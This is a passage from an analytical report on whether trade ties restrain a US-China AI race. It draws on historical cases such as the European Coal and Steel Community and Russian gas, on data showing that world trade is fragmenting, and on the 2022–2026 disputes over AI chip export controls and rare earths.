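Two features of the Japanese case could still apply. If Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI would soon decide the balance of power, a chip shortage could give them a deadline as alarming as Suzuki's. A government that controls exports through licences may also end up with a stricter policy than it intended, as Roosevelt did. The target country can see only the refusals, and may mistake a temporary or partial measure for an attempt to ruin it.

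### The European Coal and Steel Community

After the Second World War, French steelmakers needed coal from the Ruhr, the German industrial region that had supplied much of Germany's war effort. The Allies controlled the Ruhr's output at first, but could not control it indefinitely. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel under a common authority, to make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty the following year.

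The treaty created a High Authority with powers over companies in all six countries. It could tax coal and steel production, fine companies that broke the rules and, in some circumstances, set prices. A common court heard appeals. France expected to secure its coal supply and keep some control over German heavy industry. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, expected to end the Allied restrictions and have his country treated as an equal. Both governments could therefore expect to be better off with the treaty than without it.

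France and Germany have not fought since they joined the European Coal and Steel Community, but scholars disagree about how much the Community contributed to the peace. The economic historian Alan Milward argued that governments joined to serve national aims, such as France's plans for its own steel industry. The historian John Gillingham concluded that the Community's High Authority managed the coal and steel industries much less than its founders had intended, though the agreement settled the dispute over the Ruhr. The political scientist John Mearsheimer attributed Europe's long peace mainly to the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union and to nuclear weapons.

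Earlier links between French and German heavy industry help to isolate the effect of economic ties. Germans had invested in French iron mines before war broke out in 1914. In 1926 French, German, Belgian and Luxembourg steelmakers formed a cartel that shared out production, and Germany invaded the other three countries in 1940. The changes by the 1950s were mostly political. Germany had been defeated and divided, France and West Germany both feared the Soviet Union, and American troops were stationed in West Germany. The United States had also promised through NATO to defend France, so France could let German industry recover with less fear that Germany would use it against France.

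The economic tie alone therefore probably explains only a small part of the peace. The common institutions may explain more, because they gave France a legal claim to a fair share of the coal and made it harder for either country to expand its steel industry in secret. But the American guarantee probably made those institutions acceptable. A plan to create a European army failed in the French parliament in 1954, and West Germany joined NATO the next year instead. The United States and China share no stronger ally that could protect each from the other. A joint authority over AI would also be harder to run, because officials cannot measure progress in AI as easily as they can weigh coal and steel.

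### Germany and Russian gas

In 1970 West Germany agreed to supply the Soviet Union with steel pipes in return for natural gas, which began to arrive in 1973. The deal was part of a broader policy to improve relations with the Communist countries. Egon Bahr, an adviser to the future chancellor Willy Brandt, had called in 1963 for "change through rapprochement", and German politicians later spoke of "change through trade". They expected trade to give Moscow a reason to keep the peace, and some hoped it would gradually make the Soviet Union more liberal. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration tried to stop a new pipeline from Siberia, fearing that it would give the Soviet Union leverage over Western Europe. The Europeans went ahead, and the gas kept coming after the Cold War ended.

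Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. A year later, Russian and European companies agreed to build Nord Stream 2, a second pair of pipelines under the Baltic Sea, to bring more gas to Germany without crossing Ukraine. By 2021 Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas imports and about 45 per cent of the European Union's. Germany suspended approval of the finished pipelines in February 2022, two days before Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

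Selling gas to Germany did not deter Russia from attacking Ukraine. The tie was strongest with Germany, and the pipelines under the Baltic had reduced Russia's need to send gas through Ukraine. Europe's dependence on Russian gas restrained Europe more than it restrained Russia. The EU exempted the gas from its sanctions after the annexation of Crimea and from its much harsher sanctions in 2022. But dependence did not stop Germany from sending weapons to Ukraine. Russia then tried to use its leverage by cutting off gas to Poland and Bulgaria in April 2022 and reducing deliveries to Germany through the first Nord Stream pipeline that summer. It had stopped those deliveries by early September, but Germany continued to support Ukraine.

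Europe replaced most of the gas faster than many people had expected. Russia's share of EU gas imports fell to about 15 per cent in 2023. Germany bought more gas from Norway and other suppliers, opened its first terminal for liquefied gas in December 2022, and used less gas. The European gas price rose to more than ten times its normal level in August 2022, and governments spent hundreds of billions of euros protecting households and companies. Still, the collapse that some German industrialists had predicted did not happen. Economists led by Rüdiger Bachmann had forecast in March 2022 that a complete halt to Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 per cent of GDP, because buyers would find substitutes. If Russian leaders had counted on Germany's dependence to keep it out of the conflict, they overestimated that dependence.

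Critics of change through trade say that it helped pay for Russia's army and made German leaders slow to recognise the danger. Its defenders say that it eased Cold War tensions and helped make German reunification possible. Neither side can show how Moscow would have behaved without the trade. During the first Ukraine crisis, Gartzke and Lupu suggested in *What World War I can tell us about international commerce and war* (2014) that the world could learn much from 1914 if economics and war are still related as they were then. In both 1914 and 2022, the country attacked was not among those with the strongest economic ties to each other.

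Gas is easier to replace than the most advanced AI chips, because many countries sell it and ships can deliver it to any port with a suitable terminal. A country cut off from such chips might need many years to build a substitute, so the supplier's leverage would last longer. But the buyer would probably start looking for alternatives as soon as the supplier used that leverage, or even threatened to.

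### Trade between enemies

Until the end of 2024, Russia's state gas company paid Ukraine to carry some of its gas to Europe, even though the two countries were at war. Such arrangements are more common than they sound. Mariya Grinberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied them in *Trade in War* (2025). *Hope despite Hostility* (Van Heuvelen 2025) summarizes her argument that governments allow as much trade with an enemy as makes military sense and ban as much dangerous trade as they can afford to. Grinberg told MIT News that cutting trade keeps useful goods from the enemy, but that the country also loses sales and may permanently lose its markets to neutral competitors.

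A government at war decides which products to keep from its enemy mainly by how long it expects the war to last. It may let the enemy buy a product if the war is likely to end before the enemy can turn it into military strength, so it bans more products when it expects a longer war. At the start of the First World War, Britain restricted only about a fifth of the goods that it eventually kept from its enemies. A year later it still allowed trade in about half of them, and some legal trade with the enemy continued until October 1918, much of it through neutral countries.

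These findings weaken the argument that countries avoid war because they would lose trade. If governments expect to keep trading valuable goods with little military use, those goods may discourage war less than their value suggests, at least if leaders expect the war to be short. Trade between enemies can still fall steeply, as Glick and Taylor found, because Grinberg studies what governments permit, and fighting, lost shipping and expensive insurance can stop trade that is still legal. AI chips would probably be among the first goods banned, so a country that relied on an enemy for them would lose its supply at once, unless export controls had already ended it.

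### Why four cases cannot give a rate

Three of the four cases ended in war, but they are not a representative sample of trading partners. They are well known partly because they ended dramatically, and historians write little about trading partners that never considered war. Gartzke and Lupu make the same objection to using 1914 alone as a test. Even if trade makes war less likely, some trading partners will still fight, and studying only those cannot show how many wars trade prevented.

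A single war proves little about whether trade reduces the risk of war. Suppose that heavy trade halved the yearly risk of a great-power war in Europe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Over the 43 years from 1871 to 1914, the chance of at least one such war would fall from 58 per cent to 35 per cent. Trade would have made a large difference, but a war in that period would still have been unsurprising.

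Cases in which trade restrained leaders are also harder to find in the archives than decisions to go to war, which leave minutes, ultimatums and memoirs. Gartzke and Lupu point out that the leaders who care most about trade may avoid crises altogether, and that those who back down for economic reasons may call it prudence or diplomacy.

All three wars began with a quarrel over a third country or region: Serbia in 1914, China and South-East Asia in 1941, and Ukraine in 2022. The United States and China could likewise go to war over Taiwan, however much they traded with each other. Unlike Serbia in 1914, though, Taiwan trades heavily with both. In Europe and Japan, leaders also went to war when they thought peaceful commerce would leave them weaker. The Coal and Steel Community worked while an outside power guaranteed its members' security. These patterns come from cases chosen after the outcome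 was known, so they justify caution but cannot be used to estimate how likely a war over AI is.

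## How far the world economy is fragmenting

The prospect of losing trade can restrain a government only if it still has trade to lose and, on Copeland's theory, expects to keep it. World trade has reached a record, but the United States and China trade less with each other than they did two years ago. Fragmentation, the splitting of trade, investment and technology into blocs along political lines, can therefore become extensive without total world trade falling.

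### Is world trade shrinking?

World trade in goods and services will reach about $41 trillion in 2026, more than $5 trillion above 2025, according to the *Global Trade Update (December 2026)* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. Much of that increase comes from higher prices. Das's *Agricultural and traditional manufacturing trade stagnates as AI fuels global trade boom* (2026) reports that the value of goods trade is set to rise by about 18 per cent but its volume by only about 4 per cent, which implies a price rise of roughly 13 per cent. The war in the Middle East has made energy and shipping more expensive, and AI components also cost more.

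Even so, the volume of trade is growing faster than the world economy. The World Trade Organization (WTO) expects goods trade to grow by 3.9 per cent in 2026 and world output by 2.6 per cent (Keaten, 2026, *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%*). Goods trade grew by 4.6 per cent in 2025, nearly double the 2.4 per cent that the WTO had forecast that October (WTO, 2026, *Global Trade Outlook 2026*). The World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026* puts the volume of trade in 2026 at 73 per cent above its 2010 level. It would be 68 per cent above if trade had kept to its trend from 2010 to 2024.

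Exports rose from about a fifth of world output in 1990 to about 30 per cent in 2008, and were still at about 30 per cent in 2025. This levelling-off began with the financial crisis, ten years before the first of the recent tariffs.

### Trade between the blocs

Economists usually measure fragmentation by sorting countries into blocs based on their votes at the United Nations. Gita Gopinath and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund used this method in *Changing Global Linkages* (2024) and found that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, trade between a bloc leaning towards the United States and one leaning towards China fell by about 12 per cent relative to trade within the blocs. For example, if trade within the blocs had grown by 10 per cent, trade between them would have fallen by about 3 per cent. Economists at the World Trade Organization found a smaller gap, of 4 to 6 per cent.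 Both estimates predate the American tariffs of 2025.

China's share of American goods imports fell from 21.6 per cent in 2017 to 13.4 per cent in 2024. Since then, total trade between the two countries has dropped by more than 20 per cent, according to Global Issues' *Global trade reaches record $35 trillion despite conflicts* (2026), while East Asian countries have traded more with both China and North America. Robert Staiger, the WTO's chief economist, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that world trade has been resilient because tariffs reduced trade between some pairs of countries, but those countries then traded more with others (冯, 2026, *押宝AI爆发式增长，WTO首席经济学家解析关税为何对全球贸易冲击有限*).

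Some of the lost trade now goes through other countries. Caroline Freund and colleagues found in 2023 that the countries replacing China in the American market tended to be closely tied to Chinese supply chains. Suppose a factory in Vietnam buys $70 of Chinese parts and sells the finished laptop to an American for $100. The sale doesn't count as trade between the United States and China, yet Chinese suppliers would lose $70 in revenue if it stopped. Figures for direct trade therefore exaggerate how far the two economies have separated. They may still be a fair guide to political effects, since a Chinese parts maker has less reason to lobby for good relations with the United States if its customer is in Vietnam.

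Trade has also become less balanced. China's goods surplus reached a record $360 billion or so in the third quarter of 2026, and the American deficit widened to around $380 billion, according to *Global Trade To Grow 18% To Touch $41 trn* (Sangeetha G, 2026). These gaps could prompt new restrictions, because governments tend to blame the country with the surplus when factories close at home.

### Foreign investment

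Investment looks weaker than trade. Foreign direct investment, in which companies buy or build businesses abroad, rose by 6 per cent to $1.6 trillion in 2025 after two years of decline, according to UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026). That is about 1.4 per cent of world output, whereas the IMF's average for the 2000s was 3.3 per cent. Part of the earlier total was money that companies moved through low-tax countries, so real business activity fell less than these figures did.

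Foreign direct investment rose by 28 per cent to almost $1.2 trillion in the first half of 2026, according to OECD figures reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *Küresel doğrudan yabancı yatırımlar yılın ilk yarısında yüzde 28 arttı*. The United States led the increase and attracted more in the second quarter than at any time in the previous ten years. But the number of new projects worldwide kept falling, as UNCTAD (2026) reported in October, so the higher total came from fewer, larger deals.

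Industries that governments regard as strategic, such as chips, AI, critical minerals and clean energy, accounted for 44 per cent of the value of newly announced foreign investment projects in 2025, up from 16 per cent in 2020. AI made up 60 per cent of that strategic investment. American companies are the largest investors in AI projects abroad, and Europe is the main destination. Investment in East Asia, including China, fell in 2025, but UNCTAD finds no consistent shift towards investing in nearby countries. The AI boom is giving Americans a larger stake in Europe, but the stakes that Americans and Chinese held in each other's companies would matter most in a race.

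### What governments have done since 2018

In 2018 Donald Trump put tariffs on steel, aluminium and a wide range of Chinese goods. Joe Biden kept most of them and in 2024 raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 per cent. The European Union added its own duties on those cars the same year. In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on almost every trading partner, relying mainly on a 1977 law about economic emergencies. The new duties on Chinese goods climbed to 145 per cent within days, and in May the two governments agreed to reduce them.

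On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 law does not authorise tariffs. Within days Trump imposed a temporary worldwide tariff under a 1974 law that allows a rate of up to 15 per cent for 150 days unless Congress extends it. Longer-lasting tariffs need a vote in Congress or must rest on one of several narrower laws. The ruling did not affect tariffs already imposed under those laws, including the ones on steel, cars and many Chinese goods. It therefore changed the legal basis of American tariffs more than their level. In December 2026 the World Bank described the average rate as below its peak of April 2025 but still high by post-war standards.

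Uncertainty about trade policy has fallen more than tariffs have. The World Bank's index of this uncertainty, set to 100 for April 2025, was at 17 in October 2026. This is mildly good news under Copeland's theory, which holds that expectations of future trade matter more than current trade. But Chinese exporters still have little reason to count on any particular tariff rate, because they have seen a court cancel tariffs on a Friday and a president bring them back the following week.

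Governments have also spent heavily on domestic industry. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 offered $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing, and the EU set out to mobilise €43 billion for its own chip industry. Worldwide, subsidies to individual companies rose from $271 billion in 2015–2019 to $779 billion in 2020–2024, according to UNCTAD. UNCTAD also found that the yearly number of industrial policy measures promoting an industry grew by about half between 2016–2020 and 2021–2025, while the number of defensive measures nearly doubled. China, the United States and the EU together adopted half of all the measures recorded over the past decade.

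Fifty-two economies now screen foreign investment for threats to national security, up from 21 a decade ago. They reject fewer than 1 per cent of the projects they review, although the figure excludes investors who expect a refusal and never apply. Screening once concentrated on defence companies and now extends to critical technologies and data. Some governments also restrict outbound investment. Since January 2025, American rules have barred or required notice of certain investments in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI. A Chinese fund that wanted shares in an American AI laboratory, as Bostrom envisages, would have to clear a review by officials who look for that kind of purchase.

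Investment screening may still matter less to investors than the geopolitical rivalry behind it. When UNCTAD asked investment promotion agencies what had most affected foreign investment in the previous three years, 76 per cent named geopolitical tension or conflict and 12 per cent named screening or national security.

### Sovereign AI

Many governments that cannot hope to lead in AI want to avoid depending on those that do. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, calls AI sovereignty a "fuzzy political term of art" for not becoming an economic hostage. Vietnam supports a domestic champion, FPT, and research on Vietnamese-language models, while encouraging cross-border flows of talent, data and computing. India has invested in public digital systems that it also sells abroad. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund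 in 2025 for very large AI data centres.

These programmes seldom reduce trade, at least at first. A country that builds its own data centres has to import the chips, servers and networking equipment, which are mostly made in a few Asian factories, often to American designs. But the programmes do change the kind of dependence. A country that owns its chips has more time to respond to a cut-off than one that rents a foreign model, although it will eventually need new chips. The Bennett School also recommends support for open models and public purchasing from domestic companies, either of which would reduce reliance on foreign AI developers more than a data centre would.

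### Why rich countries changed course

Rivalry with China explains only part of the fragmentation. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local economies in the United States by how much their industries competed with Chinese imports. The more exposed places lost more manufacturing jobs, and more of their residents went on to disability and other benefits. A later study by Daron Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated that competition from Chinese imports cost the country 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs in total between 1999 and 2011. Cheaper goods benefited consumers across the country a little, but the losses were concentrated in particular towns, many of which had not recovered a decade later.

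Shortages then gave governments a second reason to distrust long supply chains. Hospitals ran out of masks in 2020, carmakers stopped production lines in 2021 for lack of simple chips, and Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe in 2022. In the first half of 2026, exports of liquefied gas from the Middle East fell by 47 per cent. Other suppliers made up most of the difference, and world exports fell by only about 1 per cent, according to Keaten. This supports having many suppliers rather than making everything at home, but a minister facing a shortage may well favour home production.

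Autor, Anne Beck, Dorn and Hanson found in *Help for the Heartland?* (2024) that the American tariffs of 2018–19 had no clear effect on jobs in the protected industries, while foreign retaliation reduced employment, mainly in farming. Yet people in the protected areas became more likely to vote Republican. A government can therefore gain politically from a tariff that fails economically, and would have reason to keep it even if relations with China improved. The Chinese government may mistake a tariff aimed at winning American votes for an attempt to hold China down.

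### The boom in AI goods

AI has been expanding trade even as governments have been restricting it. The WTO's category of "AI-enabling" goods includes semiconductors, servers, electronic components and the machines that make advanced chips. The value of trade in these goods grew by 16 per cent in 2024, 31 per cent in 2025 and 67 per cent year on year in the first half of 2026. They make up less than 15 per cent of goods trade but accounted for 47 per cent of its growth in that half-year. They also accounted for almost half of the growth in 2025, according to eTrade for all (2026), a UN-led partnership.

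The total value of goods trade grew by 15 per cent in the first half of 2026. Excluding AI goods, it grew by about 9 per cent, partly because energy prices rose. In the year to September, trade in AI servers rose by 104 per cent, while trade in chemicals, steel and textiles hardly changed. Without the AI boom, the effects of the tariffs and the war would probably have been much clearer in the totals.

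East and South-East Asia sell most of these goods, and North America is the main source of demand. Staiger told 冯 that the two Asian regions accounted for more than half of the growth in exports in the second quarter. The United States imports more chips and servers than any other country and exports the most AI services. In 2025 it overtook mainland China and Hong Kong as Taiwan's largest export market. The United States is therefore becoming more dependent on Taiwan and less dependent on China, which gives it more to lose from a war over the island.

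American companies are buying so much hardware largely because they are competing to build more powerful systems, so this boom is not evidence that trade is calming the AI race. If the companies cut their spending, trade growth would slow, as Staiger warns, and the exporting countries would suffer first. Those countries may come to favour open trade in AI hardware, but they also benefit if the race continues at its present speed.

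### What would a complete split cost?

The best-known estimate, as TIME and others usually report it, is that trade restrictions could shrink world output by up to 7 per cent, or $7.4 trillion. That is the top of a range IMF staff published in 2023, which starts at 0.2 per cent. In a speech that December, Gopinath said that output would fall by about 2.5 per cent if the world split into two blocs, according to how countries voted on the invasion of Ukraine, and all trade between them ended. She said the loss would be as much as 7 per cent only if economies also found it hard to adjust.

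A standard formula from trade theory shows why adjustment matters so much. Let *h*₀ be the share of its spending that a country devotes to its own products before the split and *h*₁ the share afterwards. Then

real income after ÷ real income before = (*h*₀ / *h*₁)^(1/*ε*)

where *ε* measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers when prices change. Suppose that a country spends 80 per cent at home and the split raises this to 88 per cent. If *ε* is 5, which means that substitutes are easy to find, real income falls by 1.9 per cent. If *ε* is 1.5, it falls by 6.2 per cent, although the country has given up the same imports. Buyers adapt more easily over several years than over several months, so a sudden break costs more at first than a gradual one.

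Newer estimates have not replaced the 7 per cent. In April 2025 the head of the WTO, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, also warned of a long-run loss of nearly 7 per cent if the world split into two blocs. Estimates for milder scenarios are lower, and TIME quotes an IMF figure of 1.2 per cent for a split limited to high technology and energy. Nothing so far resembles a split into two blocs. A fall of a fifth in trade between two countries that both trade more with others should cost far less.

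These are also losses to the world as a whole, which no government uses as the basis for its decisions. Poorer countries that depend on trade would lose a larger share of their income than the United States, which makes most of what it consumes. A figure of 7 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how much either AI power would give up to prevent a split. The models are weakest on technology, since most of them compare prices and quantities before and after the break and leave out the effects of scientists and companies no longer learning from each other. IMF staff thought that losing access to technology as well could raise the cost to 8 to 12 per cent of output in some countries.

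### Is "deglobalisation" the right word?

The world economy is better described as fragmenting than as generally retreating from trade. The Bennett School writes that it "has barely deglobalised at all", which is right for trade, but foreign investment has fallen a long way relative to output since the 2000s. Deglobalisation is clearest between the United States and China, where direct trade is falling and both investment and technology face new barriers. Meanwhile, the American economy is becoming more closely tied to Taiwan and Europe.

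Total trade and mutual dependence can also fall by very different amounts. In 2024 the United States imported about $439 billion of goods from China, and about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals from all countries combined. If American shops stopped selling Chinese toys and clothes, trade would fall by many billions of dollars, but hardly anyone would be in danger. Losing the rare earths would barely change the trade figures, but it could stop factories that make cars and weapons. Restrictions on advanced chips likewise reduce dependence much more than they reduce trade.

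The United States and China have so far cut much of their ordinary trade with each other, but each still relies on the other for some goods it cannot quickly replace. This could be worse for peace than either close ties or complete separation, because each country has less to lose from a rupture but still has reason to fear being cut off.

Fragmentation probably raises the risk of war only modestly. If Feng and colleagues' estimate also holds when trade falls, a 20 per cent fall would raise the risk of armed conflict by about 12 per cent. Ito's estimate for a democracy and an authoritarian state, applied the same way, implies a rise of less than 1 per cent. Neither calculation accounts for changes in which goods the two countries trade, which may matter more for AI than the total amount of trade.

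## Chips, rare earths and the rivalry between the United States and China

Since 2022 the United States and China have repeatedly threatened to withhold goods that the other cannot quickly replace. The United States restricts advanced chips and the machines that make them, and China restricts rare earths and other minerals. This is the closest thing to a test of whether mutual dependence restrains governments competing over AI. So far that dependence has restrained the trade war more than the AI race, and both countries have responded by trying to reduce it.

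### Who depends on whom

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train advanced AI. It owns no chip factories, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of its best chips. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print tiny circuits on silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these machines. Each AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly), most of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea.

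China is strongest in raw materials. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, and produces nearly all the gallium, which some specialised chips need. An AI processor contains hardly any rare earths, but chipmaking machines, hard drives, cars and missiles all use the magnets. China can therefore put pressure on the United States over chip policy by restricting the magnet exports that American carmakers need.

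*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, rates China as dominant in critical raw materials, and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. It rates the two sides as level in AI models, so a lead in chips evidently does not carry over fully to the models that run on them.

| Step | Main supplier | Who would struggle without it | Rough time to replace |
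|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | China, mainly for training | Partly done |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands | Any maker of advanced chips | About 2030 or later for China |
| Advanced fabrication | Taiwan | United States most of all | Five years for one factory, longer for the full volume |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | United States and China | Several years for China |
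| Rare-earth refining and magnets | China | United States, Europe, Japan | Three to five years for magnets, ten or more for new mines |

These times are estimates based on past projects. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024, although it already knew how to make the chips. ASML needed about two decades to turn EUV research into a machine reliable enough for factories. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, but it had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

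The United States owns few of the chokepoints it uses against China. It can restrict exports of Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips to China because they contain or depend on American technology. This dependence gives it the kind of legal authority over a hub that Farrell and Newman describe. It also needs allied governments to cooperate, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions in 2023. China does not need allies to enforce its mineral controls, but those controls are easier to escape because rare earths exist in many countries and refining them is an old technology.

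### From the first controls to the truce

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. After Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay just under the limits, BIS tightened the rules with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the real target was advanced AI and that restricting chips was a means of reaching it.

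At that stage the dependence was mostly one-sided, and it did little to restrain the United States. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory to its controls, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Each side used the other's dependence to punish it, as Waltz would have expected.

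China took a stronger measure in April 2025, after Donald Trump raised tariffs, by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week in May because it lacked magnets. The United States responded by restricting exports of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China, and both governments relaxed these measures over the summer.

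In July the United States also lifted a three-month-old ban on selling China the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had included the chip in the trade deal on magnets. This is the clearest evidence that China's mineral leverage changed American policy on AI chips. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the sales, so the magnets may not have been the only reason.

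A second round began on 29 September 2025, when the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its trade blacklist, adding thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China greatly widened its rare-earth controls and imposed controls on some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) recounts. Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks later he and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce.

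China suspended its October controls for a year but kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the ownership rule until 9 November 2026. Both governments have since extended these suspensions to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026).

Mutual dependence restrained both governments, but only after each had hurt the other. One explanation, from Fearon's account of war, is that neither government could be sure beforehand how much damage the other could do or bear. The shortages of 2025 gave them better information. When the October threat came, American officials had already learned that a magnet shortage could stop car factories within weeks, so they had more reason to take it seriously.

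### The H200 licences

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chip and far more capable than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect in January. Officials had previously refused such sales by default, but would now review applications case by case. The rule also capped the quantity sold to China at half of what Nvidia sold to American customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the change as a move from strict exclusion to managed access.

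IAPS, an AI policy think tank, calculates in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that sales at the cap would still raise China's total processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected level for 2026. IAPS also doubts that anyone could check who used the chips, so it expects some of the benefit to reach the Chinese military.

China's government was less eager for American chips than Chinese companies were. In September 2025 its internet regulator told large technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and in January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials had said the H200 could not enter the country. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reported that shipments of the H200 and similar chips had halted by November 2026. If China's leaders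 see American chips as a trap, offering to sell more of them will not make the two countries much more interdependent.

### The rule on rented compute

A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent time on one. Since November 2023, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies have needed an American licence to obtain advanced chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that officials reaffirmed this requirement in May. But a Chinese developer could legally train a model in a Malaysian data centre owned by someone else.

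The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), filed on 16 November, restricts this practice. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the centre will supply a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already have such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

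The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 chip has about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. CSIS says training GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors of an older type. The rule therefore affects customers much smaller than a leading laboratory.

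Exporters must also obtain licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's parent company is American. The bureau says chips sent to these countries are more likely than normal to be diverted. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their products manufactured abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, calls the rule the biggest move on technology controls since Trump returned to office.

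China's mineral leverage did not prevent the rule, although the truce was due to expire within two months. Domestic politics may explain this, since Democrats had won control of Congress on 3 November and officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had supplied Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. A Chinese official who had counted on magnets to keep the United States cautious would have struggled to predict how domestic politics would affect its export policy.

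### Shenzhen and China's response

On 17 November China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and promised countermeasures if it persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The next day Xi welcomed Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). They met on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, but the dispute over chips remained unresolved.

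The talks produced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from three summits in one year, while Xi had become stronger.

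On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven firms to the Entity List, its trade blacklist (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). They are Megaspeed, several related companies and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. American suppliers now need a licence to deal with them, and Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, expects officials to refuse most applications.

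China's suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was about to lapse, so China could have answered the next day by letting the ban return. Instead it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports. A Chinese trade researcher in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called this a sign of goodwill. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero gives a more strategic explanation in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). She says Chinese officials blame the new controls on divisions within the American government, so they have a reason to preserve their relationship with the president and try to stop further controls.

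Under either explanation, China held back because it still had something to lose. But it has kept its ban on exporting these minerals to American military users, and the United States has kept its restrictions on the best AI chips. Grinberg found that governments made similar distinctions in wartime.

The truce has not ended lesser disputes. In June, after the United States added Chinese companies to a list of firms it links to the Chinese military, China restricted exports to 10 American entities and barred government purchases from 46 companies, according to *China urges US to stop wrongdoings of adding Chinese firms* (2026). In August, it tightened controls on drone parts in reply to other American measures and called its response restrained, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). Each time, China chose a response much less damaging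 than a general halt to rare earth exports.

On Copeland's theory, these short extensions offer little reassurance, because an American magnet buyer or a Chinese AI developer can count on current terms for only a few weeks. The reported terms of the truce also include no commitment by either country to slow its AI development or spend more on safety. When minerals did influence chip policy, as with the H20, China got more compute. That may have eased the trade dispute, but it also gave China a better chance of catching up with the United States.

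### Are the controls making China self-reliant?

China set out to make its own chips long before the American restrictions, though these may have sped up the effort. Its 2015 industrial plan set a target of meeting 70 per cent of domestic chip demand with its own production by 2025, which China missed by a wide margin.

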